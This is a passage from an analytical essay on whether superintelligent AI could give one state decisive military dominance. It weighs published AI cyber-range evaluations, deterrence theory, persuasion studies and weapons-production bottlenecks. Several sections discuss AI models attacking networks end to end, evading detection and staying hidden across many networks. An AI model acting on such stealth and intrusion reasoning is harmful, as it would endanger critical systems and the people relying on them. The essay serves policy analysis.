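To disable a major power by hacking, an AI would have to break into many separate military networks, stay hidden in them, and shut down the important ones at the same moment. Several tests published in 2026 cover parts of this sequence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to complete the whole attack in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial machinery. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed The Last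 Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Progress has been fast on shorter tasks too. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

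However, both ranges are small networks that nobody is defending, and the AI starts with access to them and is not penalized for setting off security alerts. The results therefore show that AI can take over a weak network once it is inside, but not that it can get into a strong one or stay hidden there. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. By late October 2026, AISI had not announced results from such a range on its blog.

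OpenAI's tests provide more evidence about strong defenses. *Path to Astra* (2026) designates GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Most of the evidence OpenAI published is about finding and exploiting flaws.

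OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main experiments, in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code for a widely used browser and for the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could take over a computer through the browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. These results matter to armed forces because they use a lot of commercial software. But an attacker would rarely have the source code of an enemy's air defense system, or a copy to practice on.

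Irregular, a security company, tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "Critical" label, unless the two companies define "hardened" differently or their test setups explain the difference.

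Irregular also ran a small set of separate exercises, in which Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for Sol. The small gain in evasion matters because an attacker preparing to disable a whole military would need to stay hidden for a long time.

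The tests show that today's AI falls short of the claim mostly in stealth, scale and attacks on defended networks. A superintelligence would presumably do much better than Astra on all of these tests, so the results can't establish its limits.

### Why defense analysts doubt that hacking is decisive

Horowitz told Schneider that people tend to overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that let an attacker into any network instantly. They were discussing possible Chinese attacks on American AI companies, but his argument applies at least as well to military networks. He said cyber capabilities are real, but a state can't simply decide to launch its cyberattacks today, because attackers are constantly trying to break into hardened networks and the owners keep defending them.

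Horowitz's example was Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Horowitz considers it probably the most successful cyberattack ever to cause physical damage, and "really hard to achieve". Its creators needed years of work and detailed knowledge of the target machines. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, so the attack only delayed the program at one plant. For the claim about superintelligence to be true, something similar would have to happen across a whole country at once.

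Stuxnet also reached computers that had no internet connection, but this doesn't contradict Weisiger's claim that AGI would have no reliable way across air gaps. Getting into one isolated plant after years of preparation is much easier than getting into hundreds of isolated networks on a chosen date. Weisiger adds that cyberattacks have done real damage but have never disabled an entire society, even when a capable state was at war and had strong reasons to try.

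Even a successful cyberattack might not achieve much. In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that the damage is usually temporary because the victim can repair its systems. An attacker benefits only if it uses the outage to do something else, such as invade. Otherwise the victim recovers with its army intact and a strong reason to retaliate.

Gartzke thinks coercion is harder still. A threat works only if the victim believes it, so the attacker needs to show what it can do. But a state that reveals how it would break into a network also shows the victim what to fix, whereas parading a missile doesn't make it any less dangerous. Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks will mostly supplement conventional force, and so will mostly help states that are already strong.

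Lennart Maschmeyer explains why such operations so often disappoint in "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021). He compares hacking to older forms of subversion, in which agents secretly turn an opponent's own institutions against it. A hacker likewise depends on a system that somebody else designed and controls. This forces a trade-off between the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects and control over those effects. A hacker who hurries has less time to study the system, so the attack is likely to do little or have unintended effects. An attack that does more damage takes longer to prepare and is more likely to get out of hand or be discovered first. Maschmeyer finds that cyber operations therefore tend to be too slow, too weak or too volatile to achieve much strategically.

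If he is right, the software-only claim is very hard to defend. An attack that disables a major power would have to be very intense, yet controlled enough to spare the attacker's own economy and allies. It would also have to be ready before the attacker's lead in AI ran out.

### Whether the same limits would apply to AI

People who expect abrupt change can reply that these limits apply to human hackers, who are scarce. Stuxnet took years partly because few people could do the work. Astra needed 12 hours to break into an operating system, and a government with enough computing power could run thousands of copies at once. Much of Maschmeyer's trade-off comes from the time skilled people need to study an unfamiliar system. With far more skilled labor, an attacker could prepare an operation that was faster, more intense and better controlled than any so far.

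The trilemma would still hold, since an AI that spent a month on an operation would presumably control it better than one that spent a day. But the day's work might be good enough, and we can't tell from Maschmeyer's cases because people carried out those operations. Operations are also difficult partly because attackers lack information, which extra labor might not supply. If nobody outside an enemy's navy has seen the software on its ships, even ten thousand AI hackers would have to get hold of it before they could study it.

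AI might also weaken Gartzke's argument about coercion. A state that knows of only a few flaws in its victim's systems gives up much of its ability to attack when it reveals one. But a state whose AI finds new flaws faster than the victim can repair them could shut down one power station as a demonstration, let the victim fix the flaw, and shut down another station the next day. After several such demonstrations, the victim's leaders would have good reason to believe the next threat, though they might still refuse to give in, as countries under heavy bombing often have.

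A more ambitious reply is that many simultaneous intrusions would have a different kind of effect from a single one. A country that loses part of its electricity supply can send engineers who have phones, fuel and working computers to repair it. If it lost electricity, phones, fuel and computers together, the engineers would struggle to find out what had failed, and an outage that would normally last a day could last for weeks. Gartzke's claim that cyber damage is temporary rests on cases in which most of the victim's society kept working. Nobody has tested it against the loss of everything at once, so neither side has much evidence about that case.

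But attacking everything at once makes secrecy much harder. Suppose an AI has to hide in 500 networks until the day of the attack, and the chance of discovery is 1 percent in each, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 intrusions stay hidden is 0.7 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the AI could cut the risk in each network to 1 in 10,000, that chance would rise to 95 percent. The claim therefore depends heavily on stealth, where Astra has hardly improved on its predecessor.

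The calculation may underestimate the attacker's chances. Defenders often find intruders without concluding that war is coming, so one discovery might not expose the rest. A faster AI would also leave less time for anyone to notice. However, the networks are not really independent. If many of them run the same program, the attacker could get into all of them through a single flaw, but could also be shut out of all of them by a single repair.

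The attacker's leaders would have to estimate a cyberattack's chances of success before launching it. They couldn't rehearse it on the enemy's real networks without risking discovery, and if it only partly worked, they would be at war with a country that could still fight.

### Danzig's case for moving first

Danzig, the former Navy secretary, thinks AI makes early action in cyberspace valuable whether it favors attack or defense in the long run. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that AI automates both attacking software and defending it, and that whoever does this first gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country that moves early can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant hidden access in its opponents' systems and deter them by threatening to activate it.

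His argument only partly supports the abrupt-change view. He agrees that a short lead in software can matter a great deal, and he thinks the advantage is available now, without AGI. But he is skeptical of the concept of AGI and expects AI to advance quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. He sees AI as a new form of armament in a permanent contest over computer networks. A country that took his advice would be harder to attack and better at deterring others, but he does not suggest that it could disable a rival's armed forces.

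The usual counterargument is that defenders get the same tools. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using leading models to look for mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. OpenAI had Astra write patches for the flaws it had found. Defenders can also examine their own source code and test their own systems openly, which an attacker cannot do. Countries without a leading AI company may not have to wait long for similar tools. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the leading closed models on cyber tests by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

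Finding a software flaw is often quicker than fixing it on every system that has it. An air defense unit can't shut down its radar for an update whenever it likes, and some military equipment runs software that its makers no longer support. Suppose a rival gets equally good AI six months after the leader and then needs a year to install the fixes. The leader would have up to 18 months to use the flaws it found at the start. Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier, so the leader could keep hidden access even after the rival installs the fixes.

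A rival that knows it is behind can defend itself in cruder ways. It can disconnect important systems, keep paper maps and radios in reserve, and train its units to fight without orders from headquarters. These precautions make an army less efficient, so the threat of cyberattack can weaken a rival even if no attack occurs, but they also leave an attacker with fewer systems to disable.

### Better targeting and better decisions

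The weaker version of the claim is that an AI might find the enemy so quickly, or command so well, that its side's existing forces would be enough to win, even if hacking alone would not be.

To win a war through better targeting, software would have to use existing sensor data to locate nearly everything the enemy needs to fight, soon enough for existing weapons to hit it. Better AI would get more out of satellite images than the systems armed forces already use, but it couldn't find a vehicle that no sensor has picked up, and it would still have to tell real targets from decoys. How well it works also depends on the location. Joshi and Horowitz agree that picking out enemy ships in the Taiwan Strait is much easier than picking out soldiers in a crowded city.

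The force also needs enough weapons to hit the targets its AI finds. Joshi quoted a warning from the British Army Review in 2023 that an enemy might field more formations than the army has sensors or long-range weapons to deal with. If a country has 2,000 long-range missiles and its AI finds 10,000 targets, at least 8,000 of them will survive the first salvo unless one missile can destroy several. The best counterargument is that the AI could choose the few hundred targets whose loss would paralyze the rest. Commanders have always tried to do this, and an AI might do it far better, though the enemy can spread out or duplicate its most important assets. The stakes would be highest if the AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, because those carry the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

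Better command decisions would have to make up for everything the AI leaves unchanged, such as the number of troops and how fast they can move. Weisiger argues that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." He accepts that AGI might find the route through an enemy's defenses with the fewest losses, but he expects even that route to involve heavy losses.

A simple model gives a sense of how expensive. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed during the First World War that each side in a battle loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing and how effective each one is. If two armies start out equal in size and one is k times as effective per soldier, the better army wins with this share of its force left:

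share remaining = √(1 − 1/k)

Under Lanchester's square law, if an AI's decisions made an army 50 percent more effective than an enemy of equal size, the army would win but lose 42 percent of its soldiers. To keep its losses below 10 percent, it would have to be more than five times as effective as its enemy. A decisive military advantage means winning with acceptable losses, so a moderately better commander would not provide one against an equal opponent.

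Lanchester's model is crude because it assumes that armies fight until one is destroyed, whereas most retreat or surrender long before that, and a good commander avoids even fights. But it suggests how hacking and command might work together. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off half the enemy's units until the other half has been beaten. An army that is 50 percent more effective then loses 18 percent of its soldiers instead of 42 percent. The outage would only have to last through the first battle, so the temporary effects Gartzke describes could be very valuable to an army ready to exploit them.

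### Persuasion and political manipulation

An AI could win a war without winning any battles if it could talk the enemy into giving up. It would have to convince leaders to surrender, soldiers to disobey orders, or citizens to force their government to stop fighting, while all of them knew that an enemy was trying to influence them.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how persuasive AI already is. For part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI had an even larger advantage in raising real donations, and the people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven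 mechanisms that the researchers thought might encourage giving, such as stirring emotions and explaining what a donation would achieve.

This is strong evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people in a written conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could induce a surrender. A soldier who deserts may go to prison, while a donor loses only a little money. The participants also had no reason to think they were talking to an enemy, and a government at war can block or discredit an enemy's messages.

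Weisiger doubts that even perfect wording could convince policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He also thinks that people who suspected they were reading AGI propaganda would probably become more nationalistic and harder to govern. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't contradict him, because the researchers didn't ask participants to act against their core interests. Neither Weisiger nor the people who expect a superhuman persuader to end wars have direct evidence of what one could do.

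Manipulation seems more promising before a war, when fewer people are on their guard. If an AI moved the attitudes of one voter in ten by the nearly 13 points it achieved against the canvassers, the national average would move by about 1.3 points. That could decide a close election or a referendum on leaving an alliance, provided that people voted according to their new attitudes and nobody used a similar AI for the other side. Keeping one powerful country out of a war might help an attacker more than hacking any number of networks, but the attacker would have to wait for a close vote.

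## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country that has lost its radar, its fleet and most of its army can still destroy its enemy's cities if it has a few nuclear weapons left and a way to launch them. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a first attack a second-strike capability. As long as Russia and China have one, the advantages in hacking, targeting and command that superintelligence might bring would not let the United States defeat either of them without unacceptable losses. The abrupt-change argument therefore depends on its sixth premise, that rivals' nuclear deterrents fail.

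In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make North Korea disarm. Even if AI made their lead ten times larger, North Korea could still threaten nuclear war.

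### What a disarming strike would take

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner lists several ways superintelligence might disarm a nuclear rival. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border to sabotage the weapons and cut them off from their commanders. Interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

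He gives little detail on how any of this would work. His one real example of missile defense is an Iranian attack on Israel, in which he says Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. If the other three had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed case that a country with a large AI lead might be able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would find launchers on trucks and look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites would look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow each one. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down surviving missiles. Warheads accurate to within a few meters could be small enough to produce little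 fallout, which Pimpale thinks would cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

His argument depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale imagines AI reducing the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without the AI still pays $1 million per missile. His evidence supports a much smaller reduction than this hundredfold one. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on components and production, especially in defense, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs. But even the tenfold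 reduction he forecasts would require production to become three to five times cheaper as well.

### Hiding places and countermeasures

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. They explained their reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast that November. They accept that AI could help with every part of a disarming strike, but they doubt that it could make the whole strike reliable.

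Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean distorts the sound. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles, including waters where the defender could sabotage its sensors. The defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. On land, it could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster. A country can do most of this without advanced AI. This weakens Pimpale's cost argument, because he compares the price of interceptors with the price of missiles and silos, and a dummy truck is much cheaper than either.

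Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that it could become a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. He also thinks that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

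If nuclear weapons became harder to hide, a country could move them to places that are harder to attack. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to get around it by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defenses by travelling very long distances underwater.

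Cutting a country's leaders off from their weapons would not be enough either. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. The effects of a cyberattack usually wear off, but it might still delay a response long enough to help an attacker find the weapons.

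Countermeasures take time, though, and a country has to know it needs them. Winter-Levy says the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. He thinks the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can respond. He cites a forecast by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. But if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two years.

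Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI consider a scenario in which this tenfold speed-up happens by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. In the scenario, before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and tests at sea might keep the real one much lower.

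Winter-Levy also points out that rivals would see some preparations for a strike but might miss others. Nobody could hide thousands of new satellites or a huge network of underwater sensors. But if a country used better AI to analyze data it was already collecting, its rivals might not know that anything had changed. This is a serious problem for the gradualist argument, because a country that doesn't know its submarines can be detected has no reason to buy countermeasures such as loudspeakers.

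### The odds of destroying twelve submarines

If an attacker has to destroy twelve submarines and has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all twelve, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each.

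But the attempts might not be independent. If the attacker relied on one new way of detecting submarines, it might work on all twelve or on none. The table compares the two extremes.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that none survives, if the attempts are independent | Chance that none survives, if one method works on all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 90% |
| 95% | 54% | 95% |
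| 99% | 89% | 99% |

In the middle row, an average of 0.6 submarines survive in both cases, but the breakthrough cuts the chance of any retaliation from 46 percent to 5 percent. This favors the abrupt-change view, since superintelligence is supposed to produce this kind of discovery. A real breakthrough would probably fall between the extremes. If it had a 96 percent chance of working, and then gave a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the attacker would destroy all twelve about 85 percent of the time.

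An attacker that relies on a single method also has a single point of failure. If the defender has found a way to fool that method, all twelve submarines survive with all of their missiles, and the attacker has started a nuclear war with a country that can still launch them.

Countries keep several kinds of nuclear forces partly so that one discovery can't expose them all. A method for detecting submarines may not help find trucks hidden under netting. If the defender also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. Combined with the 54 percent chance of destroying all the submarines, that gives the attacker about a 20 percent chance of complete success. Britain, which keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines, would be much more exposed to a single discovery.

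Someone who expects abrupt change could reply that superintelligence would make several discoveries at once, and that success against submarines would make success against launchers more likely. That could be true of the research, but it is harder to believe of the attack itself, because thousands of missiles, sensors and people would have to work on the first attempt.

### How certain a leader would have to be

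The attacker's leaders would not know any of these probabilities. They could practice finding their own submarines and could track enemy submarines for months without firing. Outsiders usually know how many submarines a navy has, so the leaders might notice if their forces had failed to find one. But one of the submarines they were tracking could be a decoy, and they could not rehearse destroying everything at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that a president who did believe it would be sure enough to attack.

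Leaders might also refuse to strike for moral or political reasons, as the United States did while it alone had the atomic bomb.

Some strategists think a leader could settle for less than certainty. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly worthless, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If those supporters are right, AI could give a state more leverage in a crisis well before it made a disarming strike reliable. Pimpale similarly thinks a state could exploit the threat of such a strike without ever carrying it out. But losing two cities would still be far too great a loss for a decisive military advantage as the abrupt-change view describes it.

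The two sides disagree more about speed than about nuclear weapons. Both treat second-strike capability as the main obstacle to dominance. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could weaken confidence in retaliation. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, argues that precise conventional missiles and better surveillance are already doing so, without superintelligence. Lalwani says that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus", but she and Winter-Levy expect armed forces to need time for testing and new doctrine even then. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough for complete dominance.

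### Fear of a disarming strike

A country that fears losing its submarines will change its behavior even if they are perfectly safe, and it may do so years before anybody builds the weapons it fears. It will not react to a vulnerability it doesn't know about, as in Winter-Levy's example of hidden improvements in analysis.

The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that engineers at a Chinese helicopter institute had designed an AI system that could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. That implies a 95 percent chance of catching it, the same figure as in the arithmetic above. Army Recognition reported that the figure came from simulations, and DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare. Hunting one submarine in battle is also much easier than finding a whole fleet at once. But American officials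 can't dismiss such claims just because they are premature, since a submarine ordered today has to stay hidden for decades.

Many of the steps a frightened government can take to protect its nuclear weapons also make an accident more likely. It can let junior officers launch without orders from above, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It can also have its missile trucks drive faster, which makes crashes more likely. Horowitz (2026) writes in the Texas National Security Review that states with less confidence in their second strike also seem more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways, such as using systems that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. If this tentative conclusion is right, fear of a rival's AI could lead a country to trust its own AI too much.

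Fear could also cause a nuclear war. Brundage warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its weapons. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

The leading state can ease or worsen this fear. Lalwani advises officials to be careful how they describe a race to build a wonder weapon. Katzke and Futerman note that Americans who advocate racing to superintelligence are already giving China and Russia reason to worry. Officials in Beijing can read Aschenbrenner's prediction about their nuclear weapons, and they could start building more missiles without being sure he is right.

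## Whether better design can replace factories, tests and time

Most ways of disarming a nuclear rival need equipment that no country has yet, such as tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A superintelligence might design all of it in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. For any weapon that isn't pure software, the argument for abrupt change depends on how much of the time between an idea and a usable force goes into thinking.

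### From an observation to a fielded weapon

Lavelle describes the usual path to new military equipment in his article for the Modern War Institute. Troops notice a problem, scientists find out whether an idea for solving it is sound, engineers design and build a prototype, testers check that it works, and factories make enough of it to equip a force. The table separates what AI could speed up directly at each step from what would still have to wait.

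| Step | What AI could speed up directly | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sorting combat reports and sensor data | Collecting the data and sending it home |
| Science | Proposing materials and theories | Making samples and measuring them in a laboratory |
| Design | Nearly all of it | Getting data that nobody has collected yet |
| Prototype | Writing instructions for machines and technicians | Obtaining materials, machining parts, assembling them |
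| Testing | Planning tests and analyzing the results | Booking a range or wind tunnel and running the test |
| Production | Planning the factory and its schedule | Building it, equipping it, and finding parts and skilled workers |
| Fielding | Writing manuals and maintenance plans | Delivering the weapon and practicing with it |

Some tests are slow because they measure the effects of time. A rocket motor may have to ignite after twenty years in a bunker. Engineers can heat a motor to age it faster, but they still have to wait for it to age.

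Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, explained in 1967 why adding processors to a computer brings less and less benefit if they can share only part of the work. Amdahl's law applies to any job made up of steps that follow one another:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps AI improves, and s is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, three of them for design. If AI makes design instantaneous, seven years remain, so the program runs about 1.4 times as fast.

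Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would reach weapons in the field only if AI cut at least nine of those ten years, but design takes only three. The other steps would also have to get shorter, or the AI would have to choose weapons that need less of them.

### Where real programs lose time

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, measures how long American weapons take to reach "initial operational capability", the point when the first units can use and maintain them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 43 major programs took 11 years on average to reach this point. Another 17 have yet to reach it and are expected to take more than 12. GAO thinks the average will rise, because several programs are missing intermediate deadlines without changing their final dates.

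These figures don't prove the gradualist claim that hardware is slow, because some of the worst delays had little to do with hardware. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a system for controlling GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it. GAO had found earlier that the developers weren't addressing a growing list of users' complaints. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two in November 2025, after years of changes to an unfinished design. AI that wrote better software and finished designs before construction began might have saved much of that time.

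Even production-line delays can be partly due to problems with intellectual work. The Army and Navy get their new hypersonic missiles from the same line, where some of the workers' instructions were missing, inconsistent or unclear. The resulting bottleneck delayed the Army's second battery by at least six months. Writing clear instructions is the sort of work AI already does fairly well. GAO doesn't divide its 11 years into time spent thinking and time spent building, so nobody can calculate p for a typical program from its figures, but p may well be higher than 30 percent.

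According to the same report, 18 of 40 programs on a pathway meant to deliver prototypes or weapons within five years have, since 2018, started with immature technologies, which nobody had demonstrated in realistic conditions. Many of these programs then failed to deliver anything usable on time. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. This record is a warning for the abrupt-change side, because a superintelligence's most impressive inventions would all start out immature.

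### Four years of making more shells

The Army's 155 mm artillery shell is a simpler case because nobody had to invent anything. American factories were making about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Production had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to a Pentagon watchdog report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that an Army representative confirmed the figure was still current in July. The Army had been more optimistic a year earlier. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) put output at 40,000 a month and reported that the Army would miss its deadline by only a few months.

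Shell output rose about 2.6 times in four years, or one doubling every three years. A lack of money was not obviously the problem, since the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

Much of the shortfall came from one new plant in Mesquite, Texas, which cost the Army $469 million. It was supposed to make metal bodies for 30,000 shells a month with a high level of automation, but by March 2026 it had not produced one that met the specifications. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) explains that the contractor had tried to save time by adapting machines built for an older shell. A better production engineer might have helped, though a better shell design would not have. But Army officials already knew the plan was risky and accepted it because the machines were available.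 Even if an AI had advised against the plan, the Army would still have needed other machines.

A complete round also needs explosive, a fuze, a primer and propellant, which often come from different plants, and the Army can't make more rounds than it has of the scarcest part. It hopes to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it will need enough metal bodies to use that capacity. If it fixes the metal shortage, another part may limit production. At the opening of the Mesquite plant, an Army official told Janes that explosives and propellants took a long time to get into production (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

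Tank ammunition production has also been slow. The contractor for a new 120 mm round has delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*). But the United States was not fighting for its survival during those years, and a government that feared defeat would push its factories much harder.

### Ways around the factory

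People who expect abrupt change can reply that a superintelligence would know about these bottlenecks and plan around them, perhaps by replacing some physical tests with simulations. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992 and instead uses supercomputers and smaller experiments to check that its warheads still work. But those simulations draw on data from more than a thousand real tests and model designs that scientists already understand. An AI would have much less evidence to work from for a material that nobody had ever made. Lavelle argues that, for this reason, AI makes laboratories and wind tunnels more valuable. Armed forces have also been slow to use the methods already available. GAO found that few programs test a complete digital prototype in a simulated environment.

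The AI could also design weapons for factories that already exist. Ford converted its Louisville plant from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Adapting machines can also fail, as it did at the Mesquite plant, but an AI that understood both the machines and the product would presumably match them better.

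These two methods could shorten the seven years that remain even if design is instant. Suppose prototypes take one of those years, testing takes two and preparing a factory takes four. If simulation halves the testing, the seven years become six. If an existing factory also needs only one year of retooling instead of four, the total falls to three years, making the program 3.3 times as fast as the original ten-year one. In this invented example, choosing a weapon that an existing factory can make saves three years, the same as designing it instantly.

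Today's factories can make only weapons fairly similar to today's. A design that would ordinarily be 50 years away might need materials and tools that no factory has. A country in a hurry would therefore have to build less advanced weapons than it could design, and would keep only part of its technological lead.

Lavelle thinks governments can prepare to adopt new designs and software faster. He would have the Pentagon buy cheap, short-lived weapons in steady quantities, so that manufacturers keep flexible plants running and can switch to a new design. He would also build drones before there is software that can fly them well. When AGI arrived, a country that had done this could install the new software in drones it already owned.

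Cheap drones best support the case for abrupt change, because making them requires little new industry. In the war in Ukraine, small workshops have raised output quickly without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. A billion a year would be hard, mainly because of propellers. Their estimate assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion, so a superintelligence might do better, but the "billions of drones" in Situational Awareness would still far exceed their estimate.

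Most of the 16 million are also not weapons. Arming them would require explosives, which are already hard to produce quickly. A small drone with a range of ten miles also can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. The enemy can afford cheap drones too. Horowitz told Schneider that warfare has entered an era of "precise mass", in which nearly everyone can afford accurate weapons in large numbers. That should make a lead in drones harder to keep than a lead in stealth aircraft.

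### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious reply is that AGI would remove the limit on production itself. A factory today needs workers, and no government can manufacture more of those. If AI can control robots well enough to replace the workers, the robots can build more robots and more factories, which build still more. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this feedback loop an industrial explosion, and in *The industrial explosion* (2025) they divide it into three stages:

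1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to make and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. Using current physical technology, the robots and their factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Extremely small machines build things from the molecules up. This is nanotechnology, and it could grow much faster than ordinary factories.

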